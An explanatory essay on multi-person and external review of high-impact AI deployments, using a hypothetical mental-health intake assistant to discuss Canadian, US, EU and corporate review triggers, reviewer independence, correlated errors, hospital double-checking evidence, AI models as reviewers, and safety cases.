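# Multi-person and external review of high-impact AI deployments

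## What is a high-impact AI use, and what sends it to review?

In multi-person and external review, several people, some of them from outside the organisation, assess an AI system before it reaches the people it will affect and judge whether it should go into use. The review is partly technical, covering how the system performs, how it fails and how someone could misuse it, and partly cultural, covering whether the use fits the languages, norms, histories and rights of the people affected. Canada has had rules on such reviews for its federal departments since 2019, American federal agencies work under a looser duty, and some companies run their own schemes. All of them must first decide which uses to review, because a careful review can take months and a large organisation may adopt dozens of AI tools in a year, many of which do little harm when they fail.

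In a hypothetical case, a public health service wants a language-model assistant, a program that converses in ordinary language, to hold the first interview with people who ask for mental-health care. The assistant will work in six languages. It will ask what is wrong, how long it has gone on and whether the person has thought of suicide. Then it will write a summary and propose how soon a clinician should see the person.

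The company that built the assistant is the developer, and the health service using it is the deployer. One organisation can be both. Deployment means putting the system to real use, whether with the public or inside the organisation that built it. This is a high-impact use because a failure could seriously affect people's rights, safety, health, livelihood or access to services. The assistant could miss a suicidal patient in a language it handles badly, or send an urgent patient to the back of the queue. Using the same model to answer questions about hospital parking would not qualify, because the definition applies to the use rather than the model.

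The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, would count a system as in production once it has impacts on real clients, even during beta or user testing. By that definition, the health service's first month in two clinics is already a deployment, and the service could not delay review by calling it a pilot.

### Who could do the reviewing

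In an internal review, people who work for the developer or the deployer but did not build the system examine it. The reviewer closest to the builders is a colleague, such as an engineer at the developer who works on another product. She understands the code and could start tomorrow, but she shares a manager with the team. An internal board at the health service that includes a lawyer, a clinician and a security officer has more standing but knows less about the code.

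External reviewers are people whom neither organisation employs. The health service could hire an outside psychiatrist, a statistician, or an evaluator, which is a person or organisation that tests AI systems or assesses developers' safety practices. A regulator is more independent and may be able to demand documents without worrying about the next contract. The people affected are the least connected to either organisation. They include patients, their families, and community groups who speak the six languages. Even if they know nothing about the model, they may know a great deal about how a bad first interview affects someone.

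Distance on an organisation chart is only a rough guide to independence, though. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights organisation in Washington, distinguishes three degrees:

- **Low independence.** People with privileged access to the organisation or its systems assess their own work. They can find problems early and leave a paper trail for others to check.
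- **Medium independence.** A credible party with no great interest in the result verifies the organisation's claims, usually under a contract.
- **High independence.** Outsiders probe the system with no limit on what they ask or on how they describe what they find.

These degrees roughly match first-, second- and third-party audits, but Bogen treats the line between the second and third as blurry. She focuses on control, asking who chooses the systems and questions to examine, who decides whether the findings are published, and whether the reviewer hopes for more work from the same client or similar ones. An external reviewer can lack independence on all of these counts. METR, a research organisation that has tested advanced models in partnership with the companies that make them, has itself cautioned against treating that work as meaningful oversight, and Bogen includes it in her discussion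 of low independence.

Two audits of hiring software show how much reviews of the middle degree can vary. HireVue, which sells assessments based on video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. Another hiring company, pymetrics, let academic researchers examine its system. It paid their university through a research grant before the results were known, and gave up by contract any right to edit or withhold findings, except for proprietary information. The researchers published the contract and the budget. Other scholars still objected that the researchers had a conflict of interest, meaning a tie of money, career or friendship that could bias a reviewer's judgement.

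Bogen points out that the journalists, academics and advocacy groups with the most freedom can usually examine a system only after its release, when the harm may already have happened. In the invented case, a newspaper could test the assistant once it was talking to patients, while the colleague and the hired psychiatrist could test it beforehand, but on terms set by someone else. For free outsiders to test a system before deployment, a rule or contract has to give them access, which again raises the question of what triggers the rule.

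### Canada's route from questionnaire to reviewer

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, is a good example of how a review trigger works because the government publishes the scoring. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments to the directive in 2021, 2023 and June 2025.

A department first asks whether the directive applies. The directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, or a related assessment about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. If the invented health service were a Canadian federal department, its lawyers would have to decide whether the directive covers ranking patients by urgency. It probably does, since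 the ranking helps determine who gets care this week.

The next step is a questionnaire, a form of impact assessment, which is a written account, made before deployment, of whom a use may affect and how. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry 55 of those points and questions about impact 52, more than the other areas combined (the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: whom the department consulted, how it checks its data, how people can appeal and how it protects privacy. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score; one that earns less gets no deduction. The final score, as a share of the maximum, determines the impact level.

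A project's level determines how much scrutiny it gets. The approvals below come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Amendments proposed in 2024 would also have required an assistant deputy minister to approve projects at levels I and II.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Effects of the decision | Peer review | Approval to operate |
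|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible, short-term | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible, perpetual | At least two experts, at least two independent reports | Treasury Board |

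The 15 per cent deduction can move a project to a lower level, where it gets less review. Suppose the health service scores 140 of 169 risk points, or 83 per cent, which is level IV. If it also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80 per cent mark, and its risk score drops to 119, or 70 per cent, which is level III. The project then needs one expert instead of two, and the department's head can approve the launch. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at level IV. The deduction therefore reduces outside checking of whether the safeguards work, though there may be good reason to reward a department for having them.

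Peer review starts at level II. The department chooses reviewers from government, a university, a civil society organisation or a private vendor, or uses an advisory board specified by the Treasury Board Secretariat. At level IV, the directive limits government experts to those from a few technical bodies, including Statistics Canada and the National Research Council. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least five years of relevant work experience, or an acceptable mix of education and experience, and for both technical and ethical expertise. It also recommends including people from affected groups where possible.

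A minimum of one expert is hard to reconcile with that list. At level III, a single person could have to judge a language model's error rates, the handling of suicide risk and the quality of conversation in six languages. The guide strongly recommends several experts at every level, but a department may use only one.

The reviewers first check the questionnaire. If an answer does not match the evidence, they should pause until the department has dealt with it, because the impact level decides which of the directive's requirements apply. They then assess data quality, fairness, privacy, security, governance and several other areas. They rely largely on documents, with access to the model where possible, and need not reproduce its outputs. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones,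 and it names the reviewers and the version of the model they examined.

Before the system goes into production, the department must publish either the complete review or a plain-language summary, in English and French. If it chooses the summary, it must justify this on grounds of security, intellectual property or privacy. It must also publish the questionnaire results. The department responds in writing to the reviewers' recommendations, accepting them or giving reasons for refusing, and is encouraged but not required to publish its response.

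The reviewers cannot stop the launch. Their report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program, for consideration. This is therefore an advisory review, which can only recommend, rather than a binding review, which can stop or delay a deployment. The department chooses the reviewers, draws up their contract and decides what to do about their advice. The guide addresses the risk to independence by treating payment as a possible conflict of interest, advising departments to look for reviewers outside the department, and warning against pairs of departments that review each other's systems. Even so, the review has medium independence at best on Bogen's scale. Publication looks like the strongest part of the scheme, since a department that overrules its reviewers may have to do so publicly.

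### Definitions in place of scores

American federal agencies rely on a definition and have no comparable score. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to apply minimum risk-management practices to "high-impact AI". Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is a "principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding, or significant effect". The health examples in an appendix include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, according to Winston & Strawn, the law firm that wrote the article. The invented assistant would very likely fall under these examples.

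Without the list, an agency could use the word "principal" to avoid classifying a system as high-impact. Canada's directive covers systems that merely support a decision, but an American agency could argue that its assistant is never the principal basis for a decision because a clinician reads every summary. Whether that is true depends on what the clinician does with thirty summaries at the end of a long day, which the agency is unlikely to know before deployment.

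The clearest wording on who must review such uses is in a copy of the memorandum, possibly a draft, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025). Each agency is to establish a process for "independent review of high-impact use cases before risk acceptance", meaning before an official agrees to accept whatever risk remains. The clause itself doesn't specify how many reviewers are needed or who may serve, and it doesn't require anyone from outside the agency. A department could plausibly claim to have met it by having a second office read the file.

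The American rule also goes further than Canadian peer review by requiring an agency to stop using a system if it cannot properly mitigate the risk, though the agency itself makes that judgement. Its chief AI officer may waive requirements. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary, agencies must release such waivers publicly and report them to OMB, and had 365 days to document their practices. That period ended in April 2026. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists described M-25-21 as the replacement for the Biden administration's memorandum, and as more flexible and more agency-driven.

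Companies can also set their own triggers for review, as Microsoft does for three kinds of "sensitive use": those that could seriously affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, those that risk significant physical or psychological injury, and those that threaten human rights. Staff who plan such a use must report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI. The mental-health assistant would fit at least the second category, which is enough to require a report. The categories are easy to remember and require no calculation. But the reviewers work for Microsoft, and the process starts only when an employee recognises that a use is sensitive.

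### New uses, and uses that nobody reports

Novelty plays a small part in these triggers, though a second opinion would surely help with a use that nobody has tried before. A trigger has to be something a project's owner can check. The owner can state on a form whether a use affects health or legal rights, but judging novelty means comparing the use with everything that came before and deciding how different it must be to count as new.

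Suppose the health service had started with an assistant that booked appointments in one language, then added a second language, a question about mood, a note to the clinician, and finally the other four languages. No single step would look like a new use, but the assistant would end up interviewing people who may be suicidal. Canada partly addresses this by requiring departments to update the questionnaire when a system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada expects a new assessment for "significant modifications", but the department decides which modifications are significant.

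Every scheme above involves this kind of self-classification. In Canada, the project's own department fills in the questionnaire, and the Government of Canada tells it to select the lowest-scoring option for any question it can't answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But for risk questions it can understate the risk. A health service that had never checked how its data represented speakers of two of the six languages could get a lower risk score than one that had checked and found a problem.

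Peer reviewers' first job is to check the answers, but they join only at level II, so they never see a project that wrongly scores itself at level I. A determined outsider could still spot a bad answer, because the department has to publish its results and be ready to produce evidence on request. But the outsider would have to go looking, without the documents that a peer reviewer gets. A team can get its score wrong without acting in bad faith. If it believes in its product and knows that level II may delay it by three months, it will tend to interpret an ambiguous question in its own favor.

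The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves the same judgement to very large online platforms. They must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The second duty is close to a rule that new features trigger an assessment, but the platform makes the initial decision about whether a feature's impact is likely to be critical.

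Around the turn of 2026, people used the image-editing features of Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds and offers on the social network X, to make sexualised pictures from photographs of real people without their consent. In January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X, in part to examine whether it had carried out the required assessment before deploying Grok's features. The Commission said at the time that the risks appeared to have materialised already. Opening proceedings is not a finding of breach, but the case shows the weakness of enforcing the duty to assess risks beforehand only after deployment, since the pictures already existed when regulators asked for the assessment.

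A fixed list of dangerous uses would not necessarily have done better. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* compares the list in M-25-21 with its predecessor and finds that the newer one omits, among other things, replicating a person's likeness without consent. The list governs federal agencies and would never have applied to X, but OMB dropped that item less than a year before the Grok affair, which suggests that the next harm is hard to predict. The EU's AI Act also relies partly on lists to decide which uses need a fundamental rights impact assessment.

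### The cost of catching everything

A wider trigger could remedy this, but it would leave less time for each review. The health service might adopt forty AI tools in a year, from the interview assistant to a program that drafts staff rotas, and send them all to review. Its one qualified reviewer can work on two at a time. If each review takes two months, she finishes twelve in a year. To finish all forty, she would have to cut each review to about eighteen days, and the interview assistant would get no more time than the rota program. After reviewing many harmless tools in a row, she may also come to expect the next one to be harmless.

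These numbers are made up, and direct evidence on how broad triggers affect the quality of AI reviews is hard to find. The closest evidence here is an earlier finding by the Federation of American Scientists that federal AI guidance, added to ordinary purchasing rules, could be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate, especially when they tried to work out at what stage to assess risk. People who are unsure when to do an assessment are likely to do it late or treat it as paperwork.

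Canada's exemption for level I is a reasonable response to this, and abolishing it would be a mistake, but nobody from outside has to look at the projects that claim it. Someone with no stake in the projects could read a random sample of the low-scoring questionnaires, which would take less work than abolishing the exemption. If thirty of the forty invented tools scored at level I, checking three of them might take a few days. This would not catch every misclassified use, but teams would know that an outsider might read their answers.

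## Why more than one person, and why someone from outside?

Canada's directive requires a second expert only at level IV, where a wrong decision can do irreversible harm. Every extra reviewer takes money and time, but there are three usual reasons for adding them. Several people catch more errors than one. Outsiders don't have the builders' incentives and share fewer of their assumptions. The people who will bear the risk also have a claim to be heard, whether or not they find anything wrong.

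These arguments support different kinds of panel, though they are easy to confuse. Three engineers from another team at the developer might help with the first argument but would not address the third. A patients' group could satisfy the third even if none of its members could read a test report.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose that the interview assistant in the invented health service has 100 flaws, and that each of three reviewers misses 30 of them. If their misses are independent, so that a flaw missed by one reviewer is no more likely to be missed by the others, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, and on average fewer than three of the 100 flaws get through.

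Suppose the three reviewers trained in the same field and speak only English, and as a result all miss the same 20 flaws. For example, the assistant might mistake another language's idiom for wanting to die for a complaint about tiredness. Each reviewer still misses 30 flaws overall, so each misses ten of the other 80, or 12.5 per cent. The share that all three miss is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 per cent, so 20 flaws reach patients instead of three.

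Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure: a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, as when three backup pumps draw power from the same cable. A fourth pump on that cable adds very little. The same goes for reviewers:

| Panel | Flaws everyone misses, if misses are independent | Flaws everyone misses, with a 20% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 30% |
| Two similar reviewers | 9% | 21.3% |
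| Three similar reviewers | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Ten similar reviewers | under 0.001% | 20.0% |
| Two similar reviewers and one different | 2.7% | 6.4% |

The last row assumes that the different reviewer, perhaps a psychiatrist who grew up speaking one of the six languages, also misses 30 per cent of flaws, and that she is no more likely than usual to miss the ones in her colleagues' blind spot. Even if she were a weaker reviewer than her colleagues and missed half of all flaws, the panel would miss only 10.6 per cent, about half as many as three strong reviewers with the same training.

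The 20 per cent is invented, and the real figure for a panel of AI reviewers is unknown. But software engineers have tested the assumption of independence on programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

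It is also hard to check whether a particular set of safeguards is independent. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. A health service choosing reviewers similarly can't measure their blind spots beforehand, so it has to go by rough signs such as training, language and employer.

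### Condorcet's theorem

The best-known mathematical case for group judgement, published by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, depends on the same assumption. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern statement. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of each other. As the group grows from one odd size to the next, the probability that the majority is right keeps rising and approaches certainty. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent.

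A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent. They may still have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room, and these common causes usually push everyone's errors in the same direction.

A later version of the theorem allows for this. It shows that as a group grows, its reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence supports the right conclusion. If all the reviewers of the interview assistant work from the developer's own test report, and such reports are misleading one time in five, a panel of a thousand will be right about 80 per cent of the time. One reviewer who runs a new test could add more than all the others who only read the report.

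Unlike Condorcet's voters, reviewers can also show each other what they have found. If each of three reviewers independently misses 30 per cent of flaws, a panel that acts only on flaws that at least two of them spot unaided will miss 21.6 per cent, while a panel that acts on any single sighting will miss 2.7 per cent. But acting on single sightings also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to one sound project in ten, at least one of the three will object to 27 per cent of sound projects. The panel therefore has to discuss what its members find rather than just count votes.

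### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, typically by having two nurses verify a drug and its dose before a patient receives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found only 13 studies to include. Ten were observational and three were randomised trials, two in hospitals and one with a simulated patient. They rated three of the 13 as good quality. One of those linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that two checks work better than one.

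The trials favour double-checking slightly more than that conclusion suggests, but each has a problem. In the largest, covering 129,234 doses on three wards, errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand doses with double-checking. However, the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, and error rates fell on all the wards during the study. In the simulation, researchers planted mistakes for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Nurses who double-checked caught a wrong dose 33 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for those who didn't, but the two groups handled different drugs, and with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

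Only three of the 13 studies recorded whether the second nurse had checked independently, and the arithmetic depends on that independence. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, later measured it directly. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these, and nurses performed an independent one for 36, or 1 per cent. For 92.5 per cent the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the intended dose. Required checks made no significant difference to errors, but when nurses chose to double-check without being required to, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower. Perhaps they paid more attention when the check was their own idea, though an observational study can't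 rule out that the doses differed in some other way.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, replied to Koyama's review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but said hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That seems right, because the studies mostly tested something other than independent checking and so are weak evidence against it. But they are much better evidence that two people can carry out a required check without making two separate judgements.

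### Checking an output and reviewing a deployment

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule, similar to the nurses' check, for remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other physical traits against a database. Under Article 14(5) (European Commission, *Article 14*), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields, a false match could get someone arrested or turned back at a border.

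The Act does not require either person to come from outside. Under *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, both can come from the same organisation, one can be the person operating the system, and an automatic record of the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. The logs can show that two people clicked, but they can't easily show that the second looked at the faces before seeing the first person's decision, and the hospital studies give reason to worry about this.

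Even a perfect check of this kind doesn't review the deployment. The two verifiers decide whether a particular match is right, but neither has to ask whether the system makes more false matches for some groups than for others, or whether anyone should be scanning faces in that place at all. In the invented health service, two clinicians could read every summary the assistant writes and correct the bad ones, but they would never see a summary for a patient who gave up halfway because the assistant kept misunderstanding her. Someone reviewing the deployment could look at how many people drop out in each language.

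The difference also limits what the medication studies can tell us about AI review. A nurse who double-checks dozens of doses in a shift may stop paying attention, which is less likely to happen to a reviewer who spends two months on one project. But the reviewer often has no standard to check against, such as the label and prescription a nurse uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems. When experts disagree about method, the result can depend on which method a single reviewer chooses.

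### What outsiders add, and what they lack

The argument about incentives starts from the observation that people who want to launch a product are poor judges of whether it is ready. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, considered public comments on how to hold AI developers to account. It concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. One commenter called it a clear conflict of interest to let developers certify their own software.

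But outsiders have incentives too. Bogen's concern about repeat business is one example, and an experiment on auditor pay found that the source of the money affected what auditors reported. A campaigning group may gain members from a damning report. Bringing in outsiders replaces one set of pressures with another, which helps mainly when the new pressures point in a different direction.

I think the point about assumptions is the stronger half of the argument because it doesn't require anyone to have a bad motive. Ziosi and colleagues point out that planning decisions determine which impacts get attention, whom the organisation consults and how much risk counts as acceptable. Suppose the health service's project team defines success as an accurate record of symptoms. It could test the assistant thoroughly and honestly but never ask whether a woman whose brother has to hold the phone for her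 will mention suicide. An internal reviewer who accepts the same definition will probably approve the tests.

Insiders know things that outsiders don't. An external statistician might spend a week investigating gaps in the assistant's data that any receptionist could easily have explained. NTIA acknowledged that an organisation's own assessment benefits from access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation. It also accepted that forcing firms to open their self-assessments to outside scrutiny could make them less candid.

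This supports using a mixed panel rather than an internal one, but the insiders who explain the context can also steer the outsiders. To limit this, outsiders can write down their concerns before the insiders brief them, revise the list afterwards, and keep both versions so that readers can see which concerns were dropped after the briefing.

### The claim of the people who bear the risk

The third argument holds even if patients never find a flaw that the experts missed. Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the assistant misses suicidal patients more often than a nurse does. But whether a slightly higher miss rate is acceptable in exchange for cutting a six-week wait to two days depends partly on what matters to people, and a statistician's vote on that has no special weight.

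*Jury Theorems* describes a related view held by the philosopher David Estlund. He grants that some people are more competent judges than others, but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so people shut out of a decision could rightfully object to being ruled by the rest. Estlund was writing about democracy, but his argument applies fairly well to a public health service, since a patient in crisis can't easily go elsewhere. It applies less well to a company whose customers can leave.

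Patients have some say in a health service through the government they elect, but mainly on broad questions such as the size of the budget. Speakers of the smallest of the six languages could all vote on this issue without changing the result in a single seat. Their claim to be heard still falls well short of a veto, because patients disagree with one another and those with time to sit on a panel may be unlike those in crisis. NTIA's list of audit questions reflects this limited claim. It includes whether the organisation adequately sought the views of workers, consumers and communities, and whether it incorporated them. The second question matters more, because people have hardly been heard if their views could not have changed anything.

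### How a second reviewer can make things worse

Some objections to group review come from the same hospital research. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists complaints that double-checking adds to nurses' workload, suffers from interruptions and diffuses responsibility. Diffused responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If one careful reviewer misses 30 per cent of flaws, and two reviewers who rely on each other each miss 50 per cent, the pair together misses 25 per cent, even if their misses are independent. If each misses more than about 55 per cent, the pair does worse than the one careful reviewer.

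The usual remedy is named sign-off, and its value depends on what the reviewer signs for. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, points out that a record of a completed double-check doesn't establish that staff checked independently or attentively. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise with planted hazards, participants performed a median of one of the double-check's seven items. A signature under "reviewed and approved" would hide such omissions. A reviewer would find it harder to sign falsely under a specific statement such as "I read 200 test interviews in Portuguese and scored the suicide questions."

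Conformity is a separate problem, because reviewers who take full responsibility may still defer to each other. Koyama and colleagues describe junior nurses failing to correct senior nurses' errors, and observers saw this happen in the simulation. Discussion adds to what each member knows, as *Jury Theorems* explains, but it also makes their evidence more alike, so a panel that talks before judging may have only one opinion by the time it votes. Reviewers should therefore write down their judgements before they meet. The simulation offers some direct support for this, since nurses found both planted errors more often when they checked independently than when a colleague had primed them. But few of the required checks in the children's hospital were independent, so a rule won't be enough by itself, and someone has to collect the written judgements before the meeting starts.

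The remaining problem is delay. Westbrook and colleagues found that a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. Double-checking reduced errors by 0.86 per thousand in the large trial, so avoiding one error takes roughly 124 hours of checking. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different hospitals decades apart, but it explains why nurses complain. When a deployment is delayed, the harm falls mainly on people waiting for it. If the interview assistant would shorten the queue for mental-health care, two months of review means two more months of long waits, and some of those patients may come to harm. Reviewers can reduce the delay by working at the same time, which also helps to keep their judgements separate. Some delay will remain, however, and a health service that reviews every minor change this way will harm people by making them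 wait.

### Can an AI model be the second reviewer?

A model can read ten thousand test interviews overnight, and METR used AI agents in its investigation of OpenAI. But a second opinion from a model adds little if the model makes the same mistakes as the system under review.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On a public set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even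 when they came from different companies and had different designs, so using a better model from another company as the reviewer may not fix the problem.

The researchers then had models mark other models' answers. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones. The overrating occurred because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, and it was often greater for models from the judge's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be correct. For the interview assistant, speakers of each language would first have to score a sample of interviews, which is much of the work the health service hoped to avoid.

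Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from judging a deployment, and the models in the study are now more than a year old. The 60 per cent also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't replace the 20 per cent blind spot in the earlier calculation. Human reviewers share errors too, and the study doesn't compare them with models on this task. But it does undermine the assumption that a model from another company counts as a different reviewer.

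Meta has planned to make an AI model the main reviewer of its product risks. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, cites internal company documents that describe automating up to 90 per cent of these risk assessments. Previously, human risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what to do about them. The team would then verify that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those involving new risks, but only when the product team asked them to.

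Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents NPR saw showed the company considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. For users in the European Union, decisions would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

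Some of this is defensible. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that people can only do so much and that automation could cut duplicated effort, provided humans check it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried about the product teams. He said that most of their members aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges the teams partly on how quickly they launch products. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

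Krieger's objection would apply even to an excellent model, because the model has only the team's questionnaire answers to work from. Canada's scheme has the same weakness at level I, but a Canadian department has to publish its answers. Meta's audits might catch a team that described its project too favorably, depending on who does them and how many projects they examine, but NPR's report gives neither detail. It would be safer if the model could refer a project to human reviewers but not exempt one from human review. Its shared errors would then do less damage, because it could only add to what the reviewers catch, as long as they didn't become less careful because of it. This arrangement would also save far less of the reviewers' time, and saving time was much of the point of Meta's plan.

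## What should a technical review examine?

A product team's questionnaire answers record what the team believes about its system, and a technical review has to find out whether those beliefs are true. In the invented health service, patients will depend on much more than the language model, which is the obvious part to test because the developer already has test scores for it. They will also depend on the model's written instructions about what to ask and when to stop, the tools it can use, such as the booking system, and the data it can use, such as the patient's record. Other safeguards include a nurse who should take over when the model detects a risk of suicide, a clinician who reads its summary, and a phone line for when it breaks down. A fault in any of these can harm a patient even if the model does well.

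*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models scored on their own with the results people got using them. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Given the full scenarios, three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Some used one of the models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, less often than people without one. The two groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

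In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, so they did worse with a user than alone. Users then missed some of the good suggestions. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Of two users who described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

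Those models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking users for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario and weren't ill themselves. A health service could settle both doubts by running the same kind of trial with its own assistant and patients.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one part correctly and drawing the wrong conclusion about the whole. The paper covers companies that build the most capable models, but reviewers of a deployment can make the same error. A reviewer might test a version of the assistant with stricter filters than the one patients get. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, the model might correctly write that a patient has no suicidal thoughts today but tried to kill herself last week, and the booking system might display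 only the first half of the sentence.

Testing everything together makes the results harder to interpret, though. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that each step from a model to a larger system adds sources of variation to the result. If a full trial goes badly, the reviewer may not know whether the model, the instructions or the nurse caused the problem, so she also needs tests of the individual parts.

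A reviewer of the assistant could work through these questions:

| Question | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| What do the developer and deployer claim? | A maximum rate for a defined failure, in each language |
| How did they test it, and on whom? | The number and source of test interviews, and who marked them |
| How does it fail? | Every failed interview, sorted by the harm it could do |
| How could someone misuse it? | Records of attempts to jump the queue or read another person's summary |
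| Do the safeguards and human takeover work? | Timed drills in every language, including at night |
| What will the deployer monitor? | The measures, the limits, and who acts when a measure passes its limit |
| Which changes require a new review? | A list agreed before launch |

### The claim and the argument for it

The claim "the assistant is safe" is too vague to check. Engineers in dangerous industries instead write a safety case, which consists of a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to healthcare and high-rise buildings.

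For the invented assistant, a small part of a safety case might look like this:

- **Claim.** In fewer than 1 in 10,000 interviews does a patient state an intention to die without the assistant alerting a nurse.
- **Argument.** The test interviews resemble real ones, the people marking them would have noticed a missed alert, and patients will get the version that the developer tested.
- **Evidence.** Test results, a comparison of the test interviews with past interviews by nurses, a check on the markers' accuracy, and version records.

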